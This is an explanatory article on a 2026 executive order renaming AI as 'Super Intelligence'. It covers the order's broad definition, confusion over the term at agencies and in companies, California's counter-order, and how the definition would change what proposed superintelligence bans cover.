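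An ordinary spam filter does all of this. Suppose a filter has learned from its users' junk folders that the word "winner" appears in 2 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of other mail. If half of all incoming mail is spam, the chance that a message containing "winner" is spam is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95 percent, so the filter moves it to the junk folder. The filter runs on a machine, and people gave it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. Its word counts are a model, it makes a prediction and a decision, and the inbox is a virtual environment. It is therefore "Super Intelligence", although it can do nothing else and a careful secretary would make fewer mistakes. (A filter that only checks messages against a list of words somebody typed in might not qualify, because it has not built a model.)

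The definition is based on the kind of output a machine produces, and sets no minimum for how well the machine performs or how many things it can do. A pocket calculator probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, depends only on performance. A person whose brain became far better than anyone else's at virtually everything would be a superintelligence, but not "Super Intelligence", because the statute requires a machine. The official category is therefore broader than Bostrom's but doesn't cover all of it, though it does include nearly every superintelligence that people worry about.

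### The definition due on 28 November

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence". He also had to consider whether existing statutes should change. Wiley Rein names several that might be affected, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act.

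Nobody seems to have published a proposal by the first week of December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order required him to send his text to the president, not to publish it.

A good proposal is hard to imagine. If the new definition is as wide as the old one, Congress would be legally classifying spam filters as "Super Intelligence". If it covers only systems above some level of ability, agencies would need another name for the rest, and the order forbids them to acknowledge the obvious one, "artificial intelligence".

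Trump has talked about going further. In October he wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term in all relevant documents "and everything else". On 29 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), that he had said the new term would be mandatory in the United States, though it is unclear for whom. A president can tell agencies what to write, but such an order doesn't bind newspapers, companies or states.

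### The case for the new name

Trump himself objects mainly to the word "artificial", which he told the UN makes the technology sound fake. On 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super."

He has a point about "artificial". Artificial light is real light, but artificial flowers are not real flowers, and a newcomer can't tell which sense applies to intelligence. When the computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, there was almost nothing for it to describe. AI has since produced proofs that are as real as those written by people. Stanciuc reports that the White House also argues, in its fact sheet on the order, that the old name suggests the tools merely copy human thinking. That is also a reasonable complaint, since a program such as AlphaFold finds protein structures in a way no biologist has.

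But these reasons for dropping "artificial" don't show that "super" should replace it. "Machine intelligence" would avoid both complaints without implying anything about how capable the machines are.

The order's argument for "super" is that the technology now far exceeds what people imagined when the old term came into use, and that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. This is true of the best models, whose record in mathematics would have astonished McCarthy. But the argument fits reasonably well only for frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, while the definition covers every system that counts as AI.

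Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, offered Giella a more careful defence. He thinks the name reflects the industry's move from specialised programs to versatile ones. However, he also defines superintelligence as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field", which is very close to Bostrom's 1998 definition. That move might justify the phrase "era of Super Intelligence" in the order's title, but it doesn't justify applying the name to software already in use.

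### The objections

The most obvious objection to the new name is that the term was already in use. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". The official term differs from the older one only by two capitals and a space, so they sound the same in speech. Even careful reports on the order fail to keep them distinct. Giella notes that the industry usually writes the term as one word and Trump writes it as two, but she also writes that agencies must replace "AI" with "SI or superintelligence".

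Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires continue to use "AI". They will have to work out each time whether the two terms cover the same systems. They do under the order, but a later statute might separate them. A company asked on a federal form whether it uses SI would have to answer yes because of its spam filter, which could alarm someone who knows only the older meaning.

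Wiley Rein adds that federal language may diverge from international technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency most involved in those standards, has announced that it is updating its communications to include the new term. NIST is also the country's authority on measurement, where "SI" has long stood for the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

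### How far the name has spread

The government's websites adopted the new name within about a month. On 2 October the log at Inside the Suits recorded that AI.gov, the administration's AI policy site, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site's title was "SI.gov" and the site no longer used "AI". In the White House menu, "SI" had replaced "AI" in the phrase "Lead the World in AI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

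The fact sheet published with the order also uses the new name for earlier policies. It refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026, six months before the renaming, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". A future reader could easily take "SI policies" to mean that the Biden administration had a policy on superintelligence.

Elsewhere the two names appear side by side. Giella found that officials mostly comply but that several large agencies mix them:

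- The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.
- The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science, half have "AI" in their names.

A full conversion would be awkward in the second case, where one of the projects is called AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS. With "SI" in the name, the acronym would no longer work. Neither page is good evidence of defiance, since agencies tend to inherit project names and half-updated pages are common after any change of name.

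Companies do not have to adopt the new name, though some of their leaders have reasons to please the administration. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order. The next day Michael Dell, the head of Dell Technologies, headed a post about the company's products with "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Musk wrote on 2 October that "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests".

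Musk's version is clearer because "fka" stands for "formerly known as", which shows that he means AI in general. Dell's heading could mean either that his equipment runs AI, as most such equipment does, or that it is ready for machines far beyond human ability.

Two posts are little evidence of how companies in general now talk, and other executives still use the older meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned against handing society over to AI and wrote of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which clearly does not describe all AI.

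### California and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, answered with an executive order of his own on 30 September. State agencies will continue to use the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology ...". Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California and must deal with both governments, so a company could now call the same product SI when writing to the federal government and AI when writing to the state.

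Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objects to the wide use of the new term. In a post on 1 December, which Giella quotes, he guaranteed that from the following year Congress would use "SI" only for the most advanced large language models, those that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or are close to it.

Lieu's proposal is much better than the order's because it restores the idea that a superintelligence has to be exceptionally capable. But the phrase "close to" would let people use the name for systems that are not superintelligent, and supporters of the order might argue that today's best models are already close. The proposal also mentions only large language models, so a superintelligence built by some other method would not count. Lieu can't guarantee what Congress will write, but the order doesn't bind Congress, which can change the legal definition.

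### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

The renaming matters most for proposals to ban superintelligence, which already existed when Trump signed the order. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

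Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban with no such conditions. On 23 September 2026, six days before the order, he and Congressman Greg Casar presented a plan to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The plan would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. At the start of December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

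What such a ban covers depends almost entirely on the definition:

| System | Banned under the statement's definition? | Banned under the order's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Probably not |
| Spam filter that learns | No | Yes |
| AlphaFold | No, it has one domain | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No, on present evidence | Yes |
| AI far better than any person at nearly all mental work | Yes | Yes |

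Under the statement's definition, the ban covers no system that anyone is known to have built, whereas the order's definition would extend it to mail filters, fraud checks at banks, route planners and every chatbot. Sanders's December demand would also stop making sense if "superintelligence" meant all AI, because he asked for a pause on one group of systems and a ban on another, and the ban would already include everything he wanted to pause.

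The statement's definition also has problems. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and the second standard is much harder to meet. More importantly, the statement would prohibit development, so a regulator would have to act before the system existed, when even its makers might not know how capable it would become. The order's definition is much easier to apply, since officials only have to recognise AI, but it is no use for a ban.

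The order doesn't change any statute, and a statute banning superintelligence can define the term itself, so courts are unlikely to mistakenly apply the ban to ordinary AI such as spam filters. The difficulty would come when an executive agency had to enforce the ban. If the order still applied, the agency's guidance would call legal AI products "Super Intelligence" while using "superintelligence" for the technology that is illegal to build.

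The term is already causing confusion in public debate. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under the definition in his own order, this means that he supports AI, but under the statement's definition it means that he fully supports building the machine that Sanders wants to ban.
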